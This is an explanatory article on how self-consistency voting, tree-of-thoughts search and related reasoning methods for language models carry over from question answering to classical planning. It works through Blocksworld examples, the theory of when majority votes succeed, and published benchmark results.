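# Self-consistency, tree of thoughts and guided decoding: how far these reasoning methods carry over from answering questions to planning

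## How does making a plan differ from answering a question?

Self-consistency, tree of thoughts and guided decoding are methods for improving a language model's results without retraining it. All three work on the reasoning the model writes before its answer. Self-consistency samples many chains of reasoning for one question and returns the most frequent final answer. Tree of thoughts is a search in which the model proposes several next steps, rates the partial solutions, and extends or drops them. Guided decoding chooses among reasoning steps as the model generates them, combining the model's probability for each step with a score of the step's correctness.

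Planning here means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. It looks like another reasoning task, so a method that raises scores on maths questions might also help with planning. For a model that knows a domain's rules but has seen no solved problems from that domain, whether the method helps depends partly on how closely a plan resembles an answer to a question.

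### Language models, sampling and chain of thought

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words, where the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so it produces the same text every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so two samples from one prompt can differ.

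Temperature controls how random the sampling is. The program divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. At temperature 1 the probabilities above are unchanged. At 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it rises to 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. At 10 the four words are almost equally likely. Self-consistency needs a temperature high enough to produce different chains of reasoning, since a vote among identical chains would be pointless.

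A prompt is the text a user gives the model to continue. A zero-shot prompt contains only instructions, and a few-shot prompt adds solved examples. The examples do not change the model's weights. According to Jurafsky and Martin, they seem to help mainly by showing the task and the output format, since even examples with wrong answers can improve results.

Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out step by step before its answer. Wei and colleagues introduced it in 2022 by putting worked steps into the examples of a few-shot prompt. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Kojima and colleagues then found that simply adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" helped on many benchmarks, though often less than a prompt written for the task. Much planning research compares other methods with one of these two prompts.

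A plain chain of thought from 2023 is a weaker baseline than what a user gets today, because models have changed. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 openly downloadable models to show no working, but the models still answered at length a third of the time. Flagship commercial models no longer let users switch reasoning off. Developers now train reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, to write very long chains of thought, typically by reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final outcome (*Rethinking LLM Reasoning*, 2026).

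### What a planning problem consists of

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, define a classical planning problem by a domain, an initial state and a goal. A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment, such as "block C is on block A" or "the hand is empty". The domain supplies the actions. Each action has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before it can happen, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. In symbols, action *a* is legal in state *s* only if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and it leads to the new state

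*s′* = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*),

where del(*a*) holds the facts that the action makes false and add(*a*) the facts that it makes true. A valid plan is a sequence of actions, each legal in the state that the earlier ones have produced, whose last state contains every fact in the goal.

Researchers usually write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Blocksworld, the most common test domain, has a robot hand that moves blocks around a table one at a time. Its action for lifting a block off the table looks like this:

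```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (handempty) (ontable ?x) (clear ?x))
  :effect (and (holding ?x)
               (not (handempty))
               (not (ontable ?x))
               (not (clear ?x))))
```

To pick up block x in Blocksworld, the hand must be empty, and x must be on the table and "clear", meaning nothing is on top of it. Afterwards the hand holds x, and those three conditions are no longer true. Blocksworld has three more actions. "Put-down" places the held block on the table. "Stack" places it on another block, which must be clear. "Unstack" lifts a clear block off the block beneath it and also requires an empty hand.

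### A problem with three blocks

Block C sits on block A, and A and B stand on the table. The goal is A on B and B on C. Six actions are enough:

| Step | Action | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | C on A; A and B on the table |
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Hand holds C; A and B on the table |
| 2 | Put down C | A, B and C on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | Hand holds B; A and C on the table |
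| 4 | Stack B on C | B on C; A on the table |
| 5 | Pick up A | Hand holds A; B on C |
| 6 | Stack A on B | A on B, B on C |

No shorter plan exists, because A and B both have to move, C has to come off A first, and each move takes two actions, one to lift the block and one to set it down.

The goal has two parts, A on B and B on C, and a planner can go wrong by finishing one before it starts on the other. Suppose it starts with A on B. It takes C off A, puts C on the table, picks up A and stacks it on B. These four actions achieve half of the goal, but the planner now can't legally pick up B, because A is on top of it. It has to lift A off again, put it on the table, move B onto C and then put A back on B, for a total of ten actions. *Blocks World*, a set of notes on planning, gets the short plan by deleting steps 3 to 6, which cancel one another.

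Starting with B on C is no better. C is still on A, so A ends up at the bottom of a tower of three, which the planner must then take apart. Planning researchers call this problem the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, who described it in the 1970s, when many planning programs worked on one part of a goal at a time. The efficient plan has to interleave steps for the two parts. Counting finished parts does not reveal this, because after four actions the six-action plan and the ten-action plan each have exactly one part in place.

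### Plans compared with answers

A maths or trivia question normally has one correct answer, and a grader can compare the model's output with it. A planning problem usually has many. The ten-action plan above is clumsy but as valid as the six-action one. Valmeekam and colleagues report an example from GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model in 2023. The problem had two towers of two blocks, A on B and D on C, and the goal was to put C on A. The reference plan takes four actions: remove D, put it down, pick up C, stack it on A. GPT-4 dismantled both towers first and used six actions, and its plan counted as correct. Of 50 human volunteers who each tried one Blocksworld problem, 39 found a valid plan, and four of those plans were also longer than necessary.

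The steps of a plan are the answer, so every one has to be legal. A chain of thought about a sum can contain a slip and still end in the right number, and a grader who checks only the number will miss the slip. Valmeekam and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the same two-tower problem in PDDL, after first giving it in English. Its plan was to unstack A from B, put A down, pick up C and stack C on A. The plan has the right length and reads well, but it failed because D was still on top of C, which made the third action illegal.

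Longer plans make that standard harder to meet. If a model chose each action correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would get a six-action plan right about 74% of the time, a 16-action plan 44% of the time and a 100-action plan less than 1% of the time. Real errors are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) notes that the Blocksworld problems in PlanBench, a widely used test set, have at most five blocks and can be solved in 16 actions or fewer. The paper's own set, on which the best models now match classical planners (programs that find plans by systematic search), goes up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 actions.

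Plans are much easier to grade than most long outputs. A program can start from the initial state, apply the actions one by one, stop at the first illegal one, and compare the last state with the goal. It needs the rules but no answer key. VAL, the standard validator for PDDL, does this, and both Valmeekam and colleagues and Corrêa and colleagues used it. The check requires a formal description of the problem and a plan in the right notation. When GPT-4 wrote its plans in English, Valmeekam and colleagues used templates to translate them into PDDL, and marked an output as wrong if they could not reasonably extract a plan from it.

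Some evaluations use another language model as the judge. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) argues that this is risky for plans, because a judge that is not demonstrably better than the model it grades may be unable to solve the problem itself, and then it cannot distinguish a correct plan from a wrong one.

### The claim that the methods belong to question answering

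Gestrin, Kuhlmann and Seipp (2024), of Linköping University, distinguished planning from question answering in *NL2Plan*, which presents a system that uses a language model to turn a short text into PDDL and a classical planner to find the plan. When choosing a baseline for the system, they wrote that self-consistency, tree of thoughts and guided decoding were "developed primarily for question-answering deduction", citing a survey of reasoning in language models by Huang and Chang.

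They then went through the methods that other researchers had applied to planning, and found that each needed more help than theirs:

- Liu and colleagues had adapted tree of thoughts to planning in 2023, but their version used domain-specific examples and an explicit specification of the actions, and plain chain of thought beat it.
- RAP, a search method related to tree of thoughts, had handled Blocksworld only with hand-made adaptations and examples.
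- A 2022 method for household tasks needed examples from the same domain and a numerical encoding of every possible action.
- LLM+P and L+P, which pair a language model with a classical planner, needed at least the PDDL domain description.

That left "Let's think step by step", which asks for nothing beyond the text of the problem, and it became their baseline.

The remark is weak evidence about planning. It concerns what the inventors of the methods had in mind, which does not settle what the methods can do, and Gestrin and colleagues ran none of the three. They pointed to a planning result only for tree of thoughts, and gave no separate reason for leaving out self-consistency or guided decoding. The remark is a better reason for choosing a baseline, because we would learn little about either system by comparing one that reads a few sentences with one that also gets solved examples.

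In a survey from the same year, *Understanding the planning of LLM agents*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead classify self-consistency and tree of thoughts as planning methods, under the label "multi-plan selection". The model generates several plans for a goal, and a selection procedure returns one of them. Self-consistency uses a majority vote, and tree of thoughts uses a tree search in which the model evaluates the options.

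Part of the disagreement is over the word "plan". Huang and colleagues use it for any sequence of actions a model generates towards a goal, and their formula doesn't require the actions to be legal. Gestrin and colleagues use it for a sequence that satisfies the definition above. A method can count as planning in the looser sense without any means of detecting that D is on top of C.

### How much help a method gets

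Results on planning are hard to compare unless it is clear what the prompt contained. The kinds of help that a method may receive run from least to most:

1. A domain description states the actions and rules, in English or in PDDL, without solved problems. For Logistics, a domain in which trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages, the zero-shot English prompt from Valmeekam and colleagues also showed how to phrase each action ("load package_1 into truck_1", for instance), but it contained no solved problem.
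2. Cross-domain examples are solved problems from a different domain. When Corrêa and colleagues test a model on Blocksworld, their prompt includes one solved problem from Logistics and one from Gripper, another standard domain. Gestrin and colleagues likewise developed their prompts on Logistics alone and kept that domain out of their tests.
3. Domain-specific examples are solved problems from the same domain as the test problem. The one-shot prompts of Valmeekam and colleagues contain one. In a more elaborate version, they annotated each action of the example with the state before it, the reason it was legal and the state after it.
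4. Hand-written action lists or state formats go further still. Here a person sets out, for one particular domain, which actions the model may choose from or how it should write down the current state.

A method that works "without domain-specific examples" may use a domain description and cross-domain examples, but nothing from the last two items. The number of examples in a prompt does not show whether the prompt qualifies. The two-example prompt of Corrêa and colleagues does, while the one-example prompt of Valmeekam and colleagues does not.

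The distinction also matters in practice. Anyone who wants a plan in a new domain has to state the rules in some form, but they can give a solved example only if a person or program has already solved a problem there. Valmeekam and colleagues used a classical planner to produce their solved examples, and a user who has a working planner for the domain has little need for a language model to find the plan.

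## How does self-consistency work, and does voting help with plans?

Self-consistency is the easiest of the three methods to try on a planning problem. It needs only more samples from the same model and a way to count identical answers, with no scoring program. Counting is a problem for plans because two good plans for the same problem often differ.

### Sampling and counting

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, replaced the single chain of thought with a vote. The model gets an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, but a program samples *m* outputs instead of taking the one greedy output. Each output consists of a reasoning path *r*ᵢ and a final answer *a*ᵢ. A parser keeps the answer, which for arithmetic is the first number after "The answer is", and discards the reasoning. The method then returns the answer that occurs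 most often:

*â* = arg maxₐ [ **1**(*a*₁ = *a*) + **1**(*a*₂ = *a*) + … + **1**(*a*ₘ = *a*) ]

Here **1**(*a*ᵢ = *a*) is 1 if sample *i* ended in answer *a* and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of votes for *a*.

In one of their examples, a cyclist named Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile trip. The first comes after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far he rode between them. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sampled chain computed 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45, subtracted 20 and also got 25. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct chains, even when they differ, tend to agree on the answer more often than faulty ones do.

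They tested this on maths word problems, commonsense questions and two small symbolic puzzles, using four models of that period. The prompts contained a handful of solved examples, and each vote used 40 samples. These are some of the results for PaLM, in per cent correct:

| Benchmark | Greedy chain of thought | Vote over 40 samples |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 56.5 | 74.4 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 35.8 | 48.3 |
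| SVAMP (short word problems) | 79.0 | 86.6 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 75.3 | 81.6 |
| ARC-challenge (school science) | 85.2 | 88.7 |

The gains were smaller with weaker models. UL2, the smallest of the four, went from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K. On a puzzle that asks for the last letters of four words, it stayed at 0%, since voting cannot select an answer the model never gives. The method also worked without solved examples. With only "Let's think step by step" in the prompt, it raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 43.0% to 69.2%.

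Wang and colleagues also varied the number of samples from 1 to 40. Accuracy kept rising, but most of the gain came from the first few, so they advised starting with 5 or 10 to limit computation.

These figures are from 2022, and stronger models leave less room for improvement. *SETS* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 83.2% on 500 competition maths problems when it answered each problem once, and 87.8% with a vote over 100 samples. The newer Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 94.8% on the same problems when it answered each one once.

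### When the most common answer is the right one

A vote works if the right answer is more common than each wrong answer. It does not need a majority. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) puts this as a theorem. Let *p*₁ be the probability that one sample gives the right answer, and let *p*ₖ be the probability of wrong answer *k*. If *p*₁ is larger than every *p*ₖ, then a vote over *N* samples is right with a probability of at least

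1 − Σₖ exp(−*N*(√*p*₁ − √*p*ₖ)²),

which approaches 1 as *N* grows. If some wrong answer is more likely than the right one, the vote is right with a probability of at most exp(−*N*(√*p*ₖ − √*p*₁)²), which approaches 0.

If a model gets a sum right 40% of the time and gives each of twelve wrong answers 5% of the time, a vote over 40 samples is right at least 98% of the time. But if the model gets another sum right 30% of the time and makes the same mistake 45% of the time, a vote over 200 samples is right less than 5% of the time, which is worse than a single sample.

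*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) contains a related proof that, as the number of samples grows, the vote converges on the answer the model gives most often, whether or not it is correct. Voting therefore amplifies the model's existing preference, and it helps only if wrong answers are more scattered than right ones. This is usually true in arithmetic, where there are many ways to make a mistake but only one correct total.

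The count also depends on recognising when two answers are the same. For example, 1/√3 and √3/3 are equal but written differently. *Iterative Deepening Sampling as Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) notes that a common remedy is to compare expressions with a symbolic checker before counting. Wang and colleagues limited self-consistency to problems whose final answer comes from a fixed set, but thought it could extend to open-ended text given a good measure of whether two outputs agree.

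### Three moves in six orders

A plan rarely meets that condition. Suppose six blocks, A to F, are all on the table and the goal is to put A on D, B on E and C on F. The three moves don't interfere with each other, so they can be made in any order, which gives 3! = 6 valid plans, all of the shortest possible length.

Suppose 48% of a model's samples are valid plans, spread evenly over the six orders, so each order has a probability of 8%. One invalid plan, which might stack B on E without picking B up first, has a probability of 10%. The remaining 42% are other invalid plans that hardly ever repeat.

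The model's most frequent plan is now invalid, although the model is almost five times as likely to produce a valid plan as that invalid one. A vote over enough samples therefore returns the invalid plan. By the formula above, a vote over 5,000 samples does so at least 97% of the time.

Voting works better with the much smaller numbers of samples used in practice. With ten samples and ties broken at random, the vote returns a valid plan about 74% of the time, compared with 48% for a single sample. Invalid plans that appear only once rarely win, and the roughly five valid samples usually include two identical plans. The advantage shrinks if the model's errors are concentrated on a few invalid plans. It also disappears as the number of samples grows, so adding more eventually makes the results worse.

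A validator does much better with the same ten samples. It needs to find only one valid plan, and it doesn't matter if valid plans order their moves differently. The probability that all ten samples are invalid is 0.52¹⁰, or about 0.14%, so at least one is valid about 99.9% of the time. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) shows the same gap for maths problems. As the number of samples increased, majority voting soon levelled off, while the share of problems with at least one correct sample kept rising.

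Voting could in principle work for plans if a program counted equivalent plans together, as a symbolic checker does for fractions, but that program could discard the invalid plans without a vote. Two different action sequences are equivalent in the relevant sense if both are legal and both reach the goal, so a program that can establish this is already a validator.

Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, explicitly state the underlying assumption that all correct responses reduce to the same normalised answer, and their bounds on the accuracy of a vote apply to tasks where this holds. They also point out that knowing which samples are correct is generally not enough to determine the result of the vote, which also depends on which samples agree. In the example, 48% of the model's samples are valid, but that figure is little help in predicting the vote.

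### Tests on whole plans

The most direct test comes from Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, who used 261 Blocksworld problems of their own. Every block started on the table, and the goal was a single tower in a given order. They sampled five chains of thought at a temperature of 0.7, took the most frequent plan and broke ties at random. The table compares the vote with their earlier results from single plans, in per cent valid:

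| Prompt | Model | Single plan | Vote over five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | GPT-4-Turbo | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Rules only | Claude 3 Opus | 10.0 | 9.2 |
| Rules and "Let's think step by step" | GPT-4-Turbo | 21.0 | 18.3 |
| Rules and "Let's think step by step" | Claude 3 Opus | 10.3 | 11.8 |
| Rules and worked examples of such towers | GPT-4-Turbo | 40.6 | 24.5 |
| Rules and worked examples of such towers | Claude 3 Opus | 24.5 | 26.4 |

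In the first four rows, the model knows the rules but has seen no solved problem. Voting made no clear difference there. It changed the number of problems solved by two to seven out of 261, with an increase in one row and a decrease in the other three.

Most problems produced five different plans, so the "vote" was usually a random draw. Stechly and colleagues attribute this to planning problems having a much larger solution space than the benchmarks earlier researchers had used to test self-consistency. That is probably only part of the reason. A single tower has to be built from the bottom up, so each of these problems has exactly one shortest plan, and the six-orders difficulty does not arise. Most of the five plans must have been invalid or needlessly long, because the models were too unreliable to write the right plan twice.

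Picking one of five different plans at random is, on average, as good as taking a single sample, so it can't explain why GPT-4-Turbo's score with worked examples fell from 40.6% to 24.5%. Perhaps sampling at a temperature of 0.7 produced worse plans than the original runs' settings did.

Chen and colleagues got better results from voting on two parts of Natural Plan, a set of everyday planning tasks in plain English described in *NATURAL PLAN* (2024). In Trip Planning, the model must find a route through three to ten European cities with a fixed number of days in each. In Meeting Planning, it must schedule meetings with as many friends as possible, given travel times. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 43.4% of the trips and 43.1% of the meetings with a single answer. Voting over 100 samples raised these figures to 49.9% and 48.8%. The trip figure varied by about 6 points between repeats of the experiment,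 which is about as large as the gain.

Trip Planning suits voting better than Blocksworld does, because its constraints can leave very few acceptable answers. In one problem, a traveller has ten days for Lyon, Amsterdam and Santorini. The only direct flights connect Lyon with Amsterdam and Amsterdam with Santorini, and there is a show in Lyon on days 1 and 2. Only one itinerary fits. Chen and colleagues also had the model list the city, arrival day and departure day for each stop in a fixed format, so that identical itineraries matched exactly.

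Even so, the vote was a poor use of 100 model calls. When Chen and colleagues instead took 50 samples, had the model check each one and voted only among those it judged correct, the scores were 60.6% and 55.7%. A single answer that the model checked and revised up to five times scored 59.5% and 54.1%, with five or six calls in all.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, voting produced the largest gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with its thinking mode on, which makes it a reasoning model. A single answer solved 37.3% of the trip-planning problems, and a vote with a budget of a million output tokens solved 80.0%. For meeting planning, the scores were 50.5% and 73.4%. Some of this improvement comes from how they handled answers that ignored the required format. If their program could not read an answer, they left it out of the vote, but they counted it as a failure when it was the only answer.

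The Natural Plan results show that voting can help with some plans, but all the prompts included five solved examples of the same task. The results don't show how voting affects plans from a model given only the rules.

No one appears to have published a majority vote over whole plans on two other well-known test sets, TravelPlanner and PlanBench (at least on PlanBench's own problems). TravelPlanner is a collection of trip requests with practical constraints. *Can We Rely on LLM Agents to Draft Long-Horizon Plans?* (2024) points out that TravelPlanner's human-written plans are only a few of many feasible ones, so a vote there would have the same problem as the three moves in six orders.

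### A vote on whether the plan is correct

In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) applied self-consistency to checking plans on PlanBench. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a plan, then checked it action by action against the domain description and judged it correct, wrong, or failing to reach the goal. If the verdict was negative, the model tried again with its failed plan and the critique in the prompt, for up to ten rounds. VAL then judged the final plan.

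Bohnet and colleagues ran the check five times per plan and took the majority verdict. This vote meets Wang and colleagues' requirement of a small, fixed set of answers, one of which is right. It doesn't matter that a problem has six valid plans, because every vote is about the same plan.

The model solved 49.8% of PlanBench's 600 Blocksworld problems without checking its plans, 85.5% with one check per plan and 89.3% with five. Feedback from VAL in place of the model's own verdicts would have given 91.5%, so better verdicts could have added little. The margins of error for one check and five checks overlap, but a separate set of 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks showed a similar rise from one check to five, from 79.7% to 84.6%.

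Two checks did almost as well as five, at 84.5%. Bohnet and colleagues counted a tie as "wrong", so with two checks a plan passed only if both were positive. Two checks were probably enough because, in their error analysis, the checks often passed a bad plan and very rarely rejected a good one. Using two checks took about twice as many calls to the model, 12,200 instead of 6,300 for the 1,000 problems.

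These scores again come from prompts that included solved problems. The planning prompt had 16 from the same domain, and the checking prompt had another eight worked examples.

### Choosing one action at a time

An agent that acts step by step can vote on its next action instead of on a whole plan. This would help in the six-block example, where two of the six orders start by picking up A, two by picking up B and two by picking up C. Each of these first actions has a probability of at least 16%, so the bad plan's 10% is no longer enough to win the vote. Most environments, however, have many more than three reasonable next steps.

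*Soft Self-Consistency Improves Language Model Agents* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on voting. In one task, the model had to carry out a user's request by writing a command for Bash, the text interface of many computers. With five samples, there was no single majority command in 86% of cases. Some of the differences were trivial. For example, `ls -ltr` and `ls -trl` list files in exactly the same way, but an exact-match vote counts them as different answers.

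Their replacement drops the count. The program still samples *k* actions, but it scores each one by the probabilities that the model gave to the action's tokens as it wrote them:

score(*y*) = *f*( P(*y*₁ | *x*), P(*y*₂ | *y*₁, *x*), …, P(*y*ₙ | *y*₁ … *y*ₙ₋₁, *x*) ),

where *x* is the task, *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the tokens of the action, and *f* is the mean, the minimum or the product. The agent takes the action with the highest score. An action can win without any other sample matching it, and the scores cost nothing extra because the model computes these probabilities anyway. Wang, Prasad and colleagues chose *f* for each task on separate development problems, and used the mean for Bash and the household tasks below and the minimum for shopping.

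They tested the method with CodeLlama-34B, an openly available model, on Bash, on WebShop (buying a product that fits a description from a simulated online shop) and on ALFWorld (household chores in a text game, such as cleaning a mug). The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Method | Samples | Bash | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 27.1 | 16.0 | 18.7 |
| Self-consistency | 10 | 28.7 | 18.0 | 20.5 |
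| Soft self-consistency | 5 | 28.2 | 24.0 | 22.7 |
| Soft self-consistency | 10 | 30.0 | 24.6 | 25.2 |

Ordinary voting scored about two points higher than a single greedy attempt on each task. The soft version scored three to nine points higher, and with half the samples it beat ordinary voting on two of the three tasks. The Bash differences are smaller than the variation between runs, and the WebShop test had only 50 requests, so the evidence is strongest for ALFWorld. ALFWorld is also the closest of the three to planning, but the game reports the result of every action, whereas a planner that must write the whole plan in advance gets no feedback.

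The method needs token probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide, so Wang, Prasad and colleagues used a small open model to score the actions GPT-4 proposed. On WebShop, this scored 4 points higher than a vote over the same proposals.

A highly probable action can still be illegal, and there is some evidence that probability is a poor guide to whether a long chain of steps is correct. In the 2022 experiments on maths and commonsense questions, picking the most probable of the sampled chains improved accuracy much less than voting did. Weighting each vote by the length-adjusted probability of its chain left PaLM's GSM8K score almost unchanged, at 74.1% compared with 74.4% for unweighted voting, because the model assigned about the same probability to its right and wrong chains.

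Proofs are a closer match to planning, since a proof, like a plan, has to be right at every step. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022) reports a test on 100 five-step problems about made-up categories, with 40 samples for each. The program grouped samples that made the same logical steps and returned the proof whose group had the highest total probability. This produced a valid proof 56% of the time, against 54.5% for a single greedy chain. In the failures the researchers inspected, the model had given the wrong proof a higher overall probability than the right one, which neither voting nor probability scores can correct.

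### Agreement as a warning sign

Wang and colleagues noticed in 2022 that the share of samples behind the winning answer was closely related to accuracy, so a user could treat low agreement as a reason to doubt the answer. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested this use of agreement on agents that answered questions, not on planning. The agent searched for documents, retrieved their text and then gave a short answer to a question from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. Mehta ran each of four models ten times on each of 200 questions.

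To simulate a vote, he drew three of the ten runs and took the majority answer. He also tried a stricter rule, under which the agent answers only if all three runs agree. The results, in per cent:

| Model | One run | Vote over three | Accuracy when all three agree | Questions answered under that rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6 | 75.6 | 87.2 | 53.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5 | 82.2 | 87.8 | 61.8 |
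| GPT-5 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 88.1 | 55.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 72.3 | 73.4 | 64.7 |

Voting improved scores by between 0.1 and 2.0 points. Mehta attributes this to systematic errors, in which an early wrong action, such as a poor search, sets the agent on a bad path that repeated runs also take. Claude's errors were largely of this kind. In 61% of them, the ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, compared with 25% for Llama, which gained the most from voting.

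Answering only when all runs agreed raised three of the models to 87–88% accuracy but left 38–46% of the questions unanswered. Much of that gain comes from skipping hard questions. Among questions that were easy for most models, Mehta found that Claude did no better when its runs behaved consistently than when they didn't. The rule is still useful for someone who can pass the unanswered questions to a person.

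Voting would be much less useful for plans with several valid orders. In the six-block example, three samples all give the same plan only 0.4% of the time, and in about a quarter of those cases that plan is invalid.

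## How does tree of thoughts work?

Self-consistency takes a vote after the model has finished its chains of reasoning, so it can't help much if most chains go wrong at the first step. Tree of thoughts rates partial solutions along the way, so a program can drop a bad start before the model builds on it. Yao, Yu and colleagues at Princeton University and Google DeepMind introduced the method in *Tree of Thoughts* (2023). They drew on work that Newell, Shaw and Simon began in the 1950s, which treated problem solving as a search through a tree. Each node is a partial solution, and each branch is a step that extends it.

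### Four design choices

Tree of thoughts is a framework, and anyone who applies it to a new kind of problem has to settle four things.

The first decision in tree of thoughts is what counts as a thought. A thought is one step of the solution, and its size depends on the task. It might be one word in a crossword, one equation in a number puzzle, or a whole plan for a piece of writing. Yao and colleagues advise making thoughts small enough that the model can produce several different, promising ones, but big enough, usually more than a single token, that it can judge whether they are likely to help solve the problem.

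To generate possible thoughts, the program can run the same prompt several times if the thoughts are long, since the results will differ. Separate samples of short thoughts would often be identical, so the program instead prompts the model to list several next steps in one output.

To choose which partial solutions to extend, the program then has the same language model evaluate them, using a different prompt. The model can rate each partial solution separately, with a number from 1 to 10 or a label such as "sure", "likely" or "impossible". It can also compare all the candidates and vote for the best, which suits tasks such as writing, where quality is hard to score. Earlier search programs relied on handwritten scoring rules, as in the chess computer Deep Blue, or on a trained scorer, as in the Go program AlphaGo. Tree of thoughts needs neither, and Yao and colleagues argued that the model's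 ratings need only be roughly right to be useful.

The last choice is the search order. Breadth-first search moves all the surviving partial solutions forward by one step at a time. If *S*ₜ₋₁ is the set of partial solutions kept after step *t* − 1, the program computes

*S′*ₜ = { [*s*, *z*] : *s* ∈ *S*ₜ₋₁, *z* ∈ *G*(*s*) }

*S*ₜ = the *b* members of *S′*ₜ with the highest ratings,

where *G*(*s*) is the set of thoughts the model proposes for *s*, and [*s*, *z*] is *s* with the thought *z* added. This is beam search with a language model as the scorer. Once a partial solution drops out of the top *b*, it never comes back.

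Depth-first search keeps extending the most promising thought as far as it can. When the evaluator rates a partial solution as hopeless, the program backtracks, returning to the previous partial solution and trying the next candidate.

### One puzzle, step by step

In Game of 24, a player must make 24 from four numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing, using each number exactly once. A thought is one equation, which replaces two of the numbers with their result, so every solution has three thoughts.

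*Understanding and Implementing the Tree of Thoughts Paradigm* (2025), a tutorial with working code, reproduces the original prompts. The proposal prompt shows eight possible next steps for a different puzzle (2, 8, 8, 14), then gives the numbers the model has to work with. It doesn't state the rules or mention the target of 24. After each equation the model lists the numbers left, and a short piece of code copies them into the next prompt.

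Yao and colleagues illustrate the method with the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13. This is part of the tree:

| Step | Thought | Numbers left | Can they still make 24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No |
| 1 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes |
| 2 | 13 − 6 = 7 | 7, 9 | No |
| 2 | 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 6 | Yes |
| 3 | 4 + 6 = 10 | 10 | No |
| 3 | 4 × 6 = 24 | 24 | Solved |

To rate the first branch, the model tries (13 − 10) × 13 = 39 and 10 + 13 + 13 = 36, finds the numbers too big, and answers "impossible". The program collects three ratings for every candidate and keeps the five best candidates at each step. The branch that starts with 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6 after the second step, and 24 after the third. The model then combines the three equations into (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24.

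An ordinary chain of thought that starts with 4 + 9 has already failed, because the model continues from what it has written. Yao and colleagues found that around 60% of GPT-4's chains had failed after the first equation.

The ratings are rough, and "likely" means little more than that the numbers aren't obviously hopeless. The rating prompt contains eight worked examples, two of which are labelled "likely" because the numbers are "within a reasonable range". One of these (5, 6, 6) can make 24, as 5 × 6 − 6, but the other (5, 7, 8) can't.

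The search also depends on what the model proposes. Four different numbers allow up to 36 first equations, because there are six pairs and each pair has a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients. If the model lists about eight, it may leave out the one that works, and the rating step only considers equations on the list. Yao and colleagues tested whether proposing or rating mattered more by mixing GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5. The method solved 64% of the puzzles with GPT-4 proposing and GPT-3.5 rating, and 31% with the roles reversed. They concluded that proposing good steps was the bottleneck in this game.

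### Scores on Game of 24

The test used 100 fairly hard puzzles, ranked 901 to 1,000 out of 1,362 by how long people take to solve them. GPT-4 produced these results in May 2023:

| Method | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3 |
| Chain of thought | 4.0 |
| Self-consistency over 100 chains | 9.0 |
| Tree of thoughts, one state kept per step | 45 |
| Tree of thoughts, five states kept per step | 74 |
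| Best of 100 direct answers | 33 |
| Best of 100 chains of thought | 49 |

Tree of thoughts raised the score from 4% to 74%, the result usually quoted from the paper, but its search generated about 80 times as much text as the single chain it was compared with.

The best-of-100 rows, which count a puzzle as solved if any of the 100 attempts is right, are a fairer comparison. Yao and colleagues called this an oracle because it relies on knowing which attempts are correct, but a few lines of code can check whether an equation uses the right numbers and equals 24. Anyone could therefore have sampled 100 chains and kept a correct one. That would have cost $0.47 per puzzle, compared with $0.74 for tree of thoughts, but the success rate for tree of thoughts was still 25 points higher.

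In the same rows, 100 chains per puzzle solved only 49% of the puzzles. If every chain had an independent 4% chance of success on every puzzle, they would have solved 98%, so GPT-4 must have had almost no chance on about half of the puzzles, however often it tried. Tree of thoughts probably helped on those puzzles by making the model consider several first steps instead of the one it usually chose.

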